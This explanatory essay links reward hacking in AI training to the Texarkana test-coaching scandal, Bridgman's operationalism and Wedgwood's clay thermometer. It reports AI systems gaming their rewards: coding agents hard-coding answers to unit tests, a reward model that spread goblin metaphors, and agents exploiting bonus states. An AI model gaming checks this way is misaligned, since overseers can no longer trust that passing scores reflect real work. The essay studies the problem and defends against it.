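# Proxy objectives in AI and the older problem of measuring what we mean

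## Proxy objectives and the three older problems they resemble

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that a person, institution or machine pursues in place of a true objective. The true objective is what someone wants, whether or not anyone can write it down. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) rely on proxies throughout training. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) lists the common ones: user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passing automated tests for working code. A system can raise any of these numbers without achieving the true objective.

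Scientists had trouble measuring what they meant long before anyone trained AI systems. Physicists argued over whether a concept means anything beyond the procedure for measuring it. Psychologists asked what a test score measures, and social scientists saw indicators become less reliable after governments tied money or careers to them. An American school experiment that began in 1969 had all three problems at once.

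### The Texarkana contract

In the late 1960s, a growing number of pupils were dropping out of school in Texarkana, on the border between Texas and Arkansas. Its schools obtained federal money for a five-year programme to keep them, and spent it on performance contracting, which was new to American public schools. *Performance Contracting in Education* (Hall and Stucker, 1971) defines this as an agreement under which a firm teaches a selected group of pupils and is paid according to their measured achievement. England had used an earlier version of the idea, "payment by results", from 1863 to 1897. According to *A Study of the Effects of Performance Contracting in Michigan* (Martz, 1974), it ended because teachers had learned to beat the examinations.

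Dorsett Educational Systems, an Oklahoma firm, won the contract for 1969–70. Martz, drawing on a RAND Corporation case study, describes a programme for 351 pupils in grades seven to twelve, most of whom spent an hour a day on reading and an hour on mathematics. They worked through programmed lessons on audio-visual equipment, and good work could earn them green stamps, radios or television sets. The firm's pay depended on how far it raised achievement above a guaranteed minimum of one grade level, according to GAO's *Evaluation of the Office of Economic Opportunity's Performance Contracting Experiment*, a 1973 review by the US Congress's auditors. The first reports, early in 1970, were so encouraging that the federal Office of Economic Opportunity planned a much larger trial.

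The social psychologist Donald Campbell (1976), in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, reports that the contractors were found to be teaching pupils the answers to specific items on the final test. The evaluators concluded that Dorsett had exposed too many questions for anyone to establish a valid gain. The contractors offered what Campbell calls an "operational-definitionalist" defence, arguing that the agreed goal was defined as higher scores on that one test. Most people thought this scandalous, he writes. The school board had withheld $30,000, and Dorsett sued for it. In March 1973, as Martz recounts, the court found for Dorsett because nothing in the contract prohibited teaching to the test. The contract had no provisions on evaluation or auditing. The court therefore decided only what the firm was free to do, not what the programme was for.

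The defence assumes that "achievement" means nothing more than the score on the agreed test. If so, a pupil who had memorised the answers had achieved, and the board had no grounds for complaint. This comes close to operationalism, the physicist Percy Bridgman's view that a concept means no more than the operations used to measure it. Campbell rejects operationalism. If a meter's reading defined the quantity, the meter could never be wrong, but he points out that laboratory meters often malfunction, and that people usually find the fault through ordinary judgement and some idea of what the meter should show.

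If the board replies that it was paying for reading, whatever the contract contained, it has to explain what the scores were evidence of. Reading ability is a construct, an attribute that testers cannot observe directly and must infer from indicators such as answers to a limited set of questions. The inference works because the questions are a sample, and a pupil who can answer them can probably answer others like them. Coaching pupils on the test items raises the score but breaks that link. Psychologists discuss this problem as one of construct validity, the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of a given construct. Campbell thinks that achievement tests may well be good indicators under normal teaching aimed at general competence, so the value of a test can depend on how the pupils were taught. The boundary between teaching and coaching is not sharp either.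 When Campbell wrote, people were still debating whether a contractor should be allowed to tutor pupils on similar items from other tests.

The fee was the motive for this coaching. Campbell uses the case to illustrate what others now call Campbell's law: the more people use an indicator to make decisions, the more corrupted it becomes and the more it distorts whatever it monitors. In Texarkana, the score stopped being informative, and lessons covered test answers when they could have covered reading.

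Each of these problems can occur alone. A board can define its goal badly when no money is at stake, and a test can measure the wrong thing even when everyone teaches honestly. In Texarkana they reinforced one another, because the wording let the firm treat the score as the goal and the fee made it profitable to raise the score without teaching much reading.

The programme may still have achieved its ultimate purpose, which was to keep pupils in school. Martz gives a dropout rate of 1.7 percent for the 181 pupils who met the entry criteria and 12.4 percent for the 170 who did not. But both groups were in the programme, and without a similar group outside it, these rates are weak evidence that the programme made the difference. The local superintendent claimed more, that only eight of 800 potential dropouts had left in two years, against a normal rate of one in four. This is hard to reconcile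 with the first year's percentages, which imply about 24 leavers among 351 pupils, unless the superintendent was counting a different group. Still, a ruined proxy does not prove that the true objective suffered, so somebody has to check the objective by other means.

### How a trained system gets its objective

In reinforcement learning, the kind of training discussed here, a system tries something, receives a score, and is adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The rule that assigns the score is called the reward function. Van Roy's lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), use chess as the easy case, in which the designer can write down the whole objective: 1 for a winning position, −1 for a losing one and 0 for every other. The rule gives no points for protecting the queen, because a player cares about the queen only as a means of winning.

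Few tasks are like this. No one can list every state of a conversation and put a value on each. The online essay *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* explains that it is also impractical for people to evaluate every training episode. Developers therefore need a score that a computer can produce by itself, and for language models they get it mainly in two ways.

The first is to learn the score from human choices. A person sees two attempts at a task, A and B, and picks the better one. After collecting many such choices, developers fit a model that gives each attempt a score r, on the assumption that

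P(the person picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If two answers have equal scores, people should be equally likely to pick either. If A leads by one point, people should pick it about 73 percent of the time, and if it leads by two points, about 88 percent. Fitting means adjusting the scores until they make the choices people actually made probable. The result is a reward model, which predicts human judgements. Its output then serves as the reward for any number of attempts that no person will read. The system in training maximises that output minus a penalty, which grows as its answers move away from those of the model it started from.

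A reward model is trained only on which answers people chose, not on why they chose them. If people regularly picked answers with an authoritative tone or tidy formatting, the model may score those features highly for their own sake. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe training as exploiting such easily learned features. Some developers use a second AI model as the judge instead, which is easier to scale, but the reward then inherits that model's blind spots and biases.

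The other way is to use an automatic checker. For software, the checker runs the model's code against unit tests, small programs that each compare one piece of behaviour with the expected result. For mathematics, it compares the final answer with a known one. Confident prose does not affect the checker's result, but Wang and colleagues dispute developers' common assumption that checkers resist gaming. They argue that a check on the final answer is narrow, because it gives the same reward to a sound derivation and to a lucky guess with invented reasoning. A fixed set of unit tests is the reward now in use that most resembles the examination in Texarkana.

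### Misspecification and hacking

Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the reward function and the true objective. Wang and colleagues define it precisely using r*(x, y), the true worth of answer y to prompt x, and r̃(x, y), the score that training uses. Misspecification occurs whenever r̃ ranks answers in a different order from r*. The ranking matters more than the size of the scores, because a reward function that added ten points to the true worth of every answer would not mislead training.

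Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the proxy score while failing to achieve, or harming, the true objective. Some theorists use the term only when optimizing the proxy lowers expected performance on the true objective. In both senses, hacking is behaviour by the system, unlike misspecification, which is a fault in the reward that exists before training starts.

ChatGPT provides a mild example. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that, starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors. ChatGPT then let users choose a personality, and Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reports that "nerdy" was one of the options until March 2026. OpenAI had built a reward model to encourage the nerdy style. It happened to score answers with creatures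 higher than similar answers without them, so training made creatures more common. Rogero adds that OpenAI then used such outputs to fine-tune new models, which began to do the same. The reward was misspecified because it favored mentions of creatures, and the reward hacking was the increase in those mentions, which raised scores without improving the answers. OpenAI remarks that one "little goblin" in an answer could be harmless, which is partly why the pattern took several generations of models to become obvious.

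A small mismatch between a proxy and the true objective can have large effects. Van Roy proves this with a toy problem. An agent spends most of its time waiting in a common state. From there it can move to a halfway point, where it loses one point, and then to a goal, where it earns a large prize and the wait begins again. If the prize is 100 points and the average wait is 100 steps, an agent that keeps heading for the goal earns just under one point per step. Suppose the designer awards five points for being at the halfway point because it leads to the prize. The agent can then collect five points at every step by staying there. Under the true objective it loses one point per step, which is the worst result the problem allows.

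Something similar happened in an early experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must climb a ladder to reach a key. Researchers trained a system on human choices between short stretches of play, and it stalled at the top of the ladder. Van Roy's explanation is that people's choices partly reflect what they expect to come next, so the reward fitted to those choices gave promising positions a value of their own. Similarly, the schools in Texarkana paid for test gains, which were a step towards keeping pupils in school.

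### Three tests of sameness

One view is that reward hacking is an old problem, the Texarkana affair with a program in the contractor's place, so the diagnoses and remedies of the older sciences should carry over. Another view is that the problem is new, because capable models, which can reason about how they are being evaluated, bring what Wang and colleagues call "qualitatively new and systemic risks".

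The first view has some historical support. Campbell found that indicators were corrupted in Soviet factories as well as American schools, and he thought the problem might be universal. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned the builders of machines to be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really ...", a line that Van Roy quotes. But an old warning does not show that the old analysis is enough, and "the same problem" can mean at least three things.

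The gap between proxy and goal has the same structure in AI as in the older problems if three parts correspond: a true objective, a proxy that tracks it under ordinary conditions, and some way of raising the proxy without advancing the objective. Coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software by themselves, are a close match. Rogero reports that they often hard-code solutions to the tests that check their work, so the program returns the expected answers without doing the computation, just as a pupil who has memorised the answer key does. The correspondence would fail if trained systems regularly exploited their proxies in ways that have no counterpart in schools and offices.

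The cases look less alike in what widens the gap. Dorsett had a fee at stake, but nobody involved with the goblins wanted them or gained from them, and the ordinary training procedure was enough to produce them. The cases may also differ in optimization strength, which is how hard a process pushes on a proxy. Researchers measure it, for instance, by the number of candidate answers the process searches or by how far the trained model has moved from the starting model. Dorsett had one school year and a small staff, while a training run can try far more variations than any staff could. If the gap grows with the amount of search, this difference of degree might matter as much as a difference of kind.

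*Do the same remedies work?* The Office of Economic Opportunity tried one at once. Its larger trial, in 18 school districts with six firms, used separate tests for payment and evaluation to avoid a second Texarkana, as Martz describes. The evaluation test was an audit measure, meaning a second measure of the same goal that carries no reward and is used to check the first. Based on the evaluation results, the Office announced that the firms had done no better than ordinary schools. GAO considered the comparison unreliable, in part because most of the experimental and control groups had differed from the start in achievement, race or family income. The separate test guarded against gains from coaching but could not make up for poorly matched groups. AI developers also use an audit measure when they hold back tests that a model never sees in training. If these tests expose coached models about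 as well as they expose coached pupils, that favours the older view. If capable models learn to pass the hidden tests too, while still failing at the task, the remedy is failing in a way not seen at Texarkana.

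## Bridgman's operationalism and the reward that defines the goal

The Texarkana contractors' defence, that achievement was whatever the agreed test measured, derives from an argument about physics by the Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman. He thought that physicists had used words such as "time" and "length" without asking how to measure what they meant, and that this carelessness had led to serious mistakes.

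### Simultaneity and length

Bridgman's main example was Albert Einstein's work on time. In *The Logic of Modern Physics*, Bridgman (1927) recalls that physicists before Einstein treated simultaneity as a property of two events alone, so that two flashes of light either happened at the same time or did not. An observer can see whether two flashes in the same place are simultaneous, but comparing distant flashes requires choosing a procedure. Einstein's was to send light from each event to the midpoint between them and see whether the beams arrive together, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) explains. Two observers in relative motion can follow this procedure correctly and still disagree about whether the same two flashes were simultaneous.

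Bridgman admired this but thought physicists should have seen the possibility earlier. Newton had declined to define time because he thought everyone knew what it was. Anyone who had asked how to tell whether two distant events happened at the same time would have noticed that the procedure involves an observer, and would have allowed that the answer might depend on the observer's motion. Bridgman wanted to examine every concept in physics this way, so that physicists would never again be unprepared for a discovery.

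Bridgman's rule was that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". For a physical concept, these are the steps of measuring it, and for a mathematical concept, they are steps of reasoning. A concept without operations therefore has no meaning. Bridgman called Newton's absolute time meaningless, rather than nonexistent, because every known way of measuring time gives a relative result.

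He worked the rule out most fully for length. To measure a house plot, a person lays a rod along it end over end and counts the lengths. To measure a large tract of land, a surveyor measures one base line with a tape, sights distant points through an instrument that measures angles, and calculates the other distances. The calculation relies on light travelling in straight lines and on Euclid's geometry. Bridgman held that the rod and the light beam give two concepts, "tactual" and "optical" length, which strictly need two names. Physicists may use one name for convenience, because the two procedures give the same number, within experimental error, wherever anyone has compared them. But this agreement does not prove that they measure the same thing, and a more accurate experiment might find a difference.

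A physicist can measure the length of a moving streetcar in two ways. One is to climb aboard with a metre stick and proceed as if the car were at rest. The other, which is Einstein's, is to station observers with synchronised clocks along the street and measure the distance between the two who are level with the ends of the car at an agreed instant. Both methods give the same result when the car is standing still. When it moves, Einstein's method gives a shorter length while the metre-stick result stays the same, although nobody could detect the difference at the speed of a streetcar. The two results would seem contradictory to a physicist who used the word "length" without distinguishing the procedures.

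### Hungry rats and Bridgman's retreat

Operationalism had its greatest influence in psychology. Behaviourists wanted to study what people and animals do, and distrusted reports of inner experience. They valued operations because other people could watch and repeat them. Stanley Smith Stevens announced in 1935 that defining concepts by operations would be the revolution to end revolutions. Edward Tolman, who studied how rats solve problems, measured hunger as the time since a rat had last eaten because he needed something he could control in his experiments. He did not deny that hunger was a feeling.

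Time since feeding is a good but imperfect stand-in for hunger. Slife, Wright and Yanchar (2016), in *Using Operational Definitions in Research*, point out that two rats fed at the same moment may differ in hunger because one is more active or has a different constitution. Researchers cannot check this by measuring hunger directly, because they adopted the operational definition for lack of such a measure. They therefore have to argue that the definition fits and state how what they studied differs from what they meant to study.

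Slife and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment in which people lay in a brain scanner and looked at photographs of people they hated and people they felt neutral about. The neuroscientists published the differences in brain activity as the neural correlates of "hate", newspapers reported a "hate circuit", and the lead author suggested that courts might use such results to assess murder suspects. Critics replied that other emotions activate the same regions. The measurements may have been sound, but they did not justify the label "hate".

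Bridgman did not welcome his followers in psychology. He saw an operation as something private that he carried out and checked for himself, whereas the behaviourists wanted operations so that they could avoid private experience. In 1936 he wrote privately that he had washed his hands of Stevens. Two years later he conceded that his sentence equating concepts with operations was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". At a symposium in 1953 he said that he had "created a Frankenstein", and that he abhorred the word "operationalism" because it suggested a dogma. By then he recommended only the habit of analysing science as something people do. The strict doctrine survived without his support, mostly as a position that philosophers criticised.

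### The case against the strict doctrine

The philosopher Donald Gillies made the objection that matters most for proxies, a general form of Campbell's point about malfunctioning meters. If a measuring procedure defines a concept, the procedure is valid by definition, and nobody can sensibly ask whether it works. People can tell that a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees has failed because temperature means more to them than the thermometer's reading. They know, for instance, that a kettle on a fire gets hotter.

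The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that if each new procedure brings a new concept, science will have endless concepts of length and temperature, with no simple laws connecting them. Scientists also improve their procedures as they learn more, which makes sense only if the concept survives the change. *Operationism again*, a critique of later defences of Bridgman, argues that even two people with rulers, or one person using the same ruler twice, have strictly speaking performed different operations. To call these measurements of one length, we have to think of length as something apart from any particular operation.

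Bridgman had an answer to part of this. He allowed that several procedures might measure one thing, but he wanted scientists to show that they did before assuming it. That caution is sensible when comparing lengths measured with rods and with light beams, but it does not explain why two uses of one ruler should count as the same operation.

Einstein objected that good theories contain concepts with no measuring procedure of their own. Bridgman had complained that the curvature of space-time, which Einstein used to explain gravity, was too far from physical experience. Einstein (1949), in *Einstein's Reply to Criticisms*, answered that a physical theory does not need an operational test for each of its assertions. Bridgman already accepted some concepts of this kind, such as the stress inside a solid body, and he eventually asked only that a theory connect to operations at some point. The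 physicist R. B. Lindsay remarked that this was Einstein's position too. Another physicist, Henry Margenau, argued that operationalism excludes almost nothing if calculations on paper count as operations, but excludes a good deal of successful physics if only laboratory procedures count.

A milder reading of operationalism survives these objections. Feest (2005), in *Operationism in psychology*, argues that psychologists' operational definitions were partial and provisional specifications of how they used a concept. They named the signs they would take as evidence of hunger or anxiety, and they could change the list later. On this reading, Tolman used time since feeding as a starting point for studying hunger and never claimed that the two were the same. *Operationalism, Causality, and Quantum Theory* (2026) recommends a similar attitude in physics, where operationalism can be an opportunistic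 method for developing new theories even if it fails as an account of what concepts mean.

### The optimizer has no second opinion

Gillies's objection describes an optimizer's situation fairly well. An optimizer is a procedure that searches for whatever scores highest, and in AI training it adjusts the system. A reward function alone provides no standard by which that function could be wrong. In Van Roy's toy problem, the agent that stayed at the halfway point to collect its bonus had found the best behaviour under its rewards. Because the designer wanted the prize, they could see that the bonus was a mistake, but no calculation with those rewards alone could have shown this.

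Giving the system more knowledge does not by itself change this. A language model may be able to explain fluently why hard-coding the answers to a test is cheating. If the reward depends only on passing the test, training will reinforce hard-coding all the same, because the explanation does not enter the score. (Whether a trained system comes to adopt the reward as its own goal is a separate question.)

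Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, regards its built-in standard of success as an advantage. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview with Patel, he argued that language models trained to imitate people have no definition of a right answer, whereas in reinforcement learning "the right thing to do is the thing that gets you reward". This resembles Bridgman's definition of length by the operations used to measure it. But Sutton also called the reward function arbitrary. In chess it is winning, and for a squirrel it might have to do with getting nuts. The learner does not choose its reward function, and a designer who chooses one can choose badly. The reward defines success within the learning problem, but it does not settle whether anyone should have posed that problem.

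When developers call a new reward model an improvement on the old one, they mean that its scores fit better with an idea of helpfulness that no single procedure measures. Einstein defended using concepts in this way. A strict operationalist could not call the change an improvement, and would have to say that the developers had swapped one kind of helpfulness for another.

### What the reward hypothesis claims

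Sutton is also the source of a much broader claim, the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be adequately described as maximising total reward. The reward is a scalar, a single number at each moment, and the total is the sum of these numbers over time. Where chance is involved, the system maximises the total it can expect on average. If the hypothesis is right, a designer never needs more than a stream of numbers to express a goal.

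Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when it is right. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between outcomes. An outcome here is a whole history of observations and actions, or a gamble between several histories. A reward function expresses the goal if it ranks every possible way of behaving in the same order as the preferences do. They were interested mainly in Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest step and not on everything that came before, because these are the ones that standard training methods handle easily. They proved that a Markov reward exists for a goal if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

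- Completeness: for any two outcomes, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: a designer who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a gamble between A and C is better than a gamble between B and C at the same odds.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
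- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same first step in front of two outcomes multiplies the difference in their value by a factor between 0 and 1, which depends only on that step.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had used the first four in their theory of rational choice. These four are enough to give every history a value u, and a designer could then reward each step by the amount it adds to u. But that reward might depend on everything that had happened so far, and the system would need a perfect memory to compute it. The fifth condition removes this dependence. If a history consists of a first step t followed by h, its value becomes

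u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h),

where r(t) is the reward for the step and γ(t) is the discount, the factor by which the step scales everything after it. Now compare two continuations, A and B, after the same first step. The reward r(t) cancels, which leaves

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)].

The first step can shrink the difference between A and B, or remove it altogether, but it can never reverse their order.

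Some simple goals need a reversal. Suppose a robot passes through two rooms, turning left or right in each, and the designer wants it to turn a different way in the second room from the first. Changing the first turn reverses which second turn is better, so a reward that depends only on the current room and turn cannot express this goal. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proved that there are tasks no Markov reward can express, and Bowling and colleagues trace a case like the two rooms to the fifth condition. The two-room case is easy to fix, because an ordinary reward works if the description of the second room includes the robot's first turn.

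Limits cause a problem that is harder to fix. Suppose a taxi company wants as many trips per day as possible, provided that its cars average no more than one traffic violation a day. Driving style A gives 20 trips and one violation, and style B gives 30 trips and two, so the company prefers A. Style C is very cautious, with ten trips and no violations. Now suppose a coin toss each morning decides between A and C, or between B and C. The first arrangement averages 15 trips and half a violation, and the second averages 20 trips and one violation. Both respect the limit, so the company should prefer the second. Mixing in C has reversed its preference between A and B, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues show that such goals can violate continuity as well.

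Living things may have goals like this. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that hunger and other drives work as minimum requirements, each with its own set point, which makes them hard to reduce to one number. Completeness is also open to dispute. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, note that some philosophers regard values such as happiness and justice as incomparable. Incomparability differs from indifference, because a person who is indifferent between two things has compared them and found them equal.

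In *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, Skalse and Abate prove that no scalar Markov reward can express certain multi-objective, risk-averse and "modal" tasks. Modal tasks concern what a system could do as well as what it does. Bowling and colleagues decline to call the hypothesis true or false. The disagreement is less about the mathematics than about which goals the word "all" covers in the hypothesis. The taxi company's goal is enough to refute the hypothesis if it covers every goal a sensible person might hold, but the hypothesis is a theorem if it covers only goals that meet the five conditions.

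### A claim about representation

Still, the reward hypothesis is not a form of operationalism. An operationalist about AI would claim that the goal is to maximise whatever reward the designer writes down. Sutton's hypothesis is that every goal can be expressed by some reward. A designer can accept this and still write the wrong reward, just as someone can believe that every French sentence has an English translation and still translate badly. Bowling and colleagues also start with the preferences and then look for a reward that matches them, so their framework makes clear what a mismatch would be.

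Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, explicitly separate a reward function's form from its meaning, as one might with a sentence. A reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences that the whole reward function expresses, and different functions can express the same preferences. Multiplying every reward by ten, for example, leaves every preference unchanged. On their account, different rewards may well give the same goal, whereas Bridgman's rule was that different operations give different concepts.

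They also discuss a kind of change to the reward that preserves its meaning, which shows what went wrong at Van Roy's halfway point. Designers often add bonuses for intermediate progress. Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that such bonuses can change which behaviour is best unless they take a particular form. In that form, the designer gives each state a number, and the bonus for a move is the new state's number minus the old one's, ignoring any discounting. If the halfway point has the number five and every other state has zero, the agent gains five points on arriving, loses five on leaving, and gets no bonus for staying. It still loses one point for each step it stays, as it did under the true objective, so heading for the prize is again the best plan. Van Roy's faulty bonus expressed a different goal because it gave the agent five points for every step at the halfway point.

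The formal theory retains part of Bridgman's view. When the goal belongs to a designer, Bowling and colleagues define it as preferences over what the designer observes. If a sound program and a rigged one would produce exactly the same observations, no goal in this framework can favour the sound one. This is looser than strict operationalism, because any observation may count and no single procedure is privileged, but the meaning of a goal still depends only on what can be observed. Ordinary goals often concern more than that. Someone who wants honest friends wants them to be honest even about things that will never be discovered.

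A reward does help to define the goal when preferences are incomplete. The taxi company may never have decided how much delay a small gain in safety is worth, and writing a reward function forces it to decide. The reward can't misrepresent an earlier preference on that point because the company had none, although the company may come to regret its choice. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan ask designers to learn what they give up when they express a goal as a reward, because many researchers now take the reward hypothesis for granted.

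For most rewards in use, Feest's reading fits best. Developers choose a score because it usually accompanies what they want, and they can replace it when it stops doing so. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that operational definitions currently suit the study of how capable systems are. Alignment, the problem of making systems act as people intend, depends more on clear concepts, because it also concerns what systems must not do. Provisional definitions are harmless only while someone can revise them. Tolman could treat time since feeding as a rough guide to hunger because nothing in his laboratory was raising that number without also making the rats hungrier. A training run keeps optimizing for whatever score it is given, so the designer has to notice when high scores no longer accompany good work.

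## Using a measure outside the range where it was checked

Bridgman knew from his own laboratory that a measure can stop working beyond a certain range. He produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had reached before, and every known gauge broke down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that he kept breaking his own records and had to establish a succession of new measures. Each time, he had to ask whether "pressure" on the new gauge meant the same thing as on the old one.

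An instrument can keep giving readings outside the range where it works, which makes the problem harder to notice than if it had broken. Johann Gmelin, who was in Siberia between 1733 and 1743, recorded a temperature of −120°F and trusted it because a thermometer was "not subject to the same deception as the senses". NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's 2004 book of that name, explains that the mercury had frozen in the tube. Mercury freezes at about −40°F, but the scale on the glass continued below that point, so Gmelin could still read a temperature from it.

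Bridgman thought numbers and words both encourage this mistake. Because the number line is infinite, it is easy to suppose that a physical quantity is too, and "our verbal machinery has no built-in cutoff".

### Wedgwood's clay thermometer

The English potter Josiah Wedgwood worked on the opposite end of the scale in *An Attempt to Make a Thermometer* (1782). Mercury boils at about 600°F, far below the heat of a kiln, and potters could describe their fires only with phrases such as "bright red" and "white heat". Wedgwood noticed that clay shrinks permanently when fired, and shrinks more in a hotter fire. He made clay pieces half an inch wide, fired them, and slid each one between two converging brass rulers. The further a piece slid before it stuck, the more it had shrunk. He divided the rulers into 240 degrees, with zero at a red heat visible in daylight. His hottest furnace reached 160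 degrees, which meant the clay had lost more than a quarter of its width.

This scale let potters compare fires, but no one could tell what its degrees meant in Fahrenheit. In 1784 Wedgwood, in *An Attempt to Compare and Connect the Thermometer for Strong Fire*, linked the two scales through a piece of silver, which expands when heated. He first compared silver with mercury. Between 50°F and the boiling point of water, one division of silver's expansion corresponded to 20¼ Fahrenheit degrees. Up to the boiling point of mercury, it corresponded to 20. He then heated silver and clay together in a large oven and found two points of contact:

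- 2¼ clay degrees matched 66 silver divisions, or 50 + 66 × 20 = 1,370°F.
- 6¼ clay degrees matched 92 silver divisions, or 50 + 92 × 20 = 1,890°F.

Four clay degrees therefore covered 520 Fahrenheit degrees, or 130 each, and the clay zero was at about 1,077°F. If clay kept shrinking in proportion to heat, his furnace had reached 1,077 + 160 × 130 = 21,877°F.

Wedgwood had compared clay with silver over four degrees and was now using the result at 160. Similarly, he had checked the silver against mercury only up to 600°F and then relied on it at 1,890°F. He repeated the trials, and they agreed so well that he had "little apprehension of any material error". But he could not learn from trials within the same four degrees what happened above them. The values below, which the NYU notes take from Chang, show how the error grew further from the range he had tested.

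| | Clay degrees | Wedgwood's conversion | Modern value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red heat visible in daylight | 0 | 1,077°F | 1,036°F |
| Silver melts | 28 | 4,717°F | 1,763°F |
| Gold melts | 32 | 5,237°F | 1,948°F |
| Cast iron melts | 130 | 17,977°F | 2,100–2,190°F |

The chemist John Frederic Daniell challenged these figures without a better thermometer. Anyone who had worked with silver crucibles knew that silver melts very soon after it reaches a bright red heat. The extra fuel and draught needed to melt it could not justify a melting point more than four times the temperature of red heat. He also pointed out that smiths weld iron when its surface begins to melt, yet Wedgwood's table put the melting point of cast iron more than 5,000 degrees above the lowest welding heat. *On the Measurement of High Temperatures* adds that the table had copper melting below silver, an error that anyone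 with slight experience of metals and crucibles should have noticed.

Wedgwood looked for an independent check. After reading that Lavoisier and Laplace had measured heat by the amount of ice a hot body melts, he dropped a heated clay piece into a hollow in a block of ice and weighed the water. Three trials with the same piece, heated each time in boiling water, gave 22 grains of water, then 12, then less than three drops, because the water was soaking into the ice and refreezing. To his "great mortification", he gave up on the method, and he kept his conversion.

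### Overlap and conformity

Chang proposes two conditions for extending a measure into a new range. The first, overlap, requires the old and new measures to agree where both work. The second, conformity, requires the new measure to fit whatever the concept already means in the new range.

Chang argues that conformity can be tested even where nobody has yet measured anything, because people do many things with heat besides measuring it. A potter brings a kiln to white heat by the same process that warms a kettle, only for longer, and the kiln cools through ordinary temperatures on its way down. More fuel gives more heat, and a hot body warms a cold one it touches. These operations connect the two ranges without a thermometer, and Daniell's argument about silver relied on them. A strict operationalist, who defines temperature as whatever the thermometer measures, would have had to ignore that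 argument.

Chang compares Wedgwood's conversion to "three twisted planks held together with a few nails". The planks are mercury, silver and clay, and the nails are the few points where Wedgwood compared them. The French chemist Guyton de Morveau tried to repair the conversion with the same method and also failed. He compared clay with platinum and cut the value of a clay degree from 130 Fahrenheit degrees to 62½. But Daniell, in *On a New Register-Pyrometer, for Measuring the Expansions of Solids* (1830), points out that Guyton's comparison stopped at the melting point of antimony. Above that, Guyton assumed uniform shrinkage and got 8,696°F for cast iron. His correction also lowered the clay zero to 517°F, which falsely implies that iron glows visibly in daylight at a temperature below the boiling point of mercury.

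Daniell's own figure for cast iron was 3,479°F. Two French chemists, whose work he had not known, obtained 3,164°F by melting ice. The agreement between unrelated methods was good evidence against Wedgwood, but both figures were about 1,000 degrees too high. Chang argues that the rival methods were at first as poorly established as the clay, and that their main strength was that they agreed with one another. At low temperatures, Claude Pouillet found closer agreement in 1837. He measured the freezing point of mercury as −40.5°C with an electrical thermometer that he had matched to an air thermometer, and six alcohol thermometers came within half a degree of that.

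### When training leaves the tested range

A reward model can score any text, but the human choices it learned from are usually between answers that the starting model wrote. During training, the language model's answers change, perhaps becoming longer or more confident, until they no longer resemble the ones people compared, but the reward model still scores them. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes the usual result, in which the score keeps rising while the quality of the answers, as people judge it, stagnates or falls.

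More judgements of the starting model's answers do not solve this. Suppose that no setting of the reward model reproduces human judgement exactly. With unlimited data, fitting finds the setting θ° that has the lowest error on the starting model's answers. After some training, a different setting θ* would have the lowest error on the current answers. By definition,

error of θ° on current answers ≥ error of θ* on current answers,

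and Ackermann and colleagues note that the two are typically equal only at the first step. A straight line fitted to a short piece of a curve has the same limitation. More points on that piece give a better line for it, but the line is just as wrong further along.

Developers cannot see the problem in the charts they watch during training. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes the two standard curves, one for the reward and one for the distance between the current model and the starting model. Quality can already be falling while the reward rises, as intended, and the distance stays within the limit the developers set. They find out only if they run a separate evaluation, which, according to *Evaluation Blindness*, they frequently skip or run only at the end.

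Chang's conditions help show what that evaluation should contain. For overlap, developers need human judgements of the answers the model gives now. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes collecting new labels after a certain number of training steps as the usual remedy. Collecting them too often wastes information in the existing labels, but if developers wait too long, the model moves into regions where the reward is unreliable. For conformity, developers need checks like Daniell's, which draw on what people know apart from the score. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends looking for answers that receive an unusually high reward but weak support from an independent check. It also advises testing the trained model with something other than the reward model used to train it.

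New judgements are expensive, so Ackermann and colleagues reweight the old ones. If the current model is three times as likely as the starting model to write one answer in a pair, and twice as likely to write the other, that comparison counts six times as much. The reward model then fits best on the kinds of answers the current model writes. On summarisation and chatbot tasks, this gave significantly better results than standard training. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) also adapts the reward model to the latest answers during training, and reports faster training.

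Reweighting old data has limits. Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound that grows in proportion to the largest weight but shrinks only with about the square root of the number of comparisons. If the largest weight is ten times bigger, the same guarantee requires roughly a hundred times as many comparisons. If the starting model was very unlikely to write a certain kind of answer, the old data probably contains no example of it to reweight.

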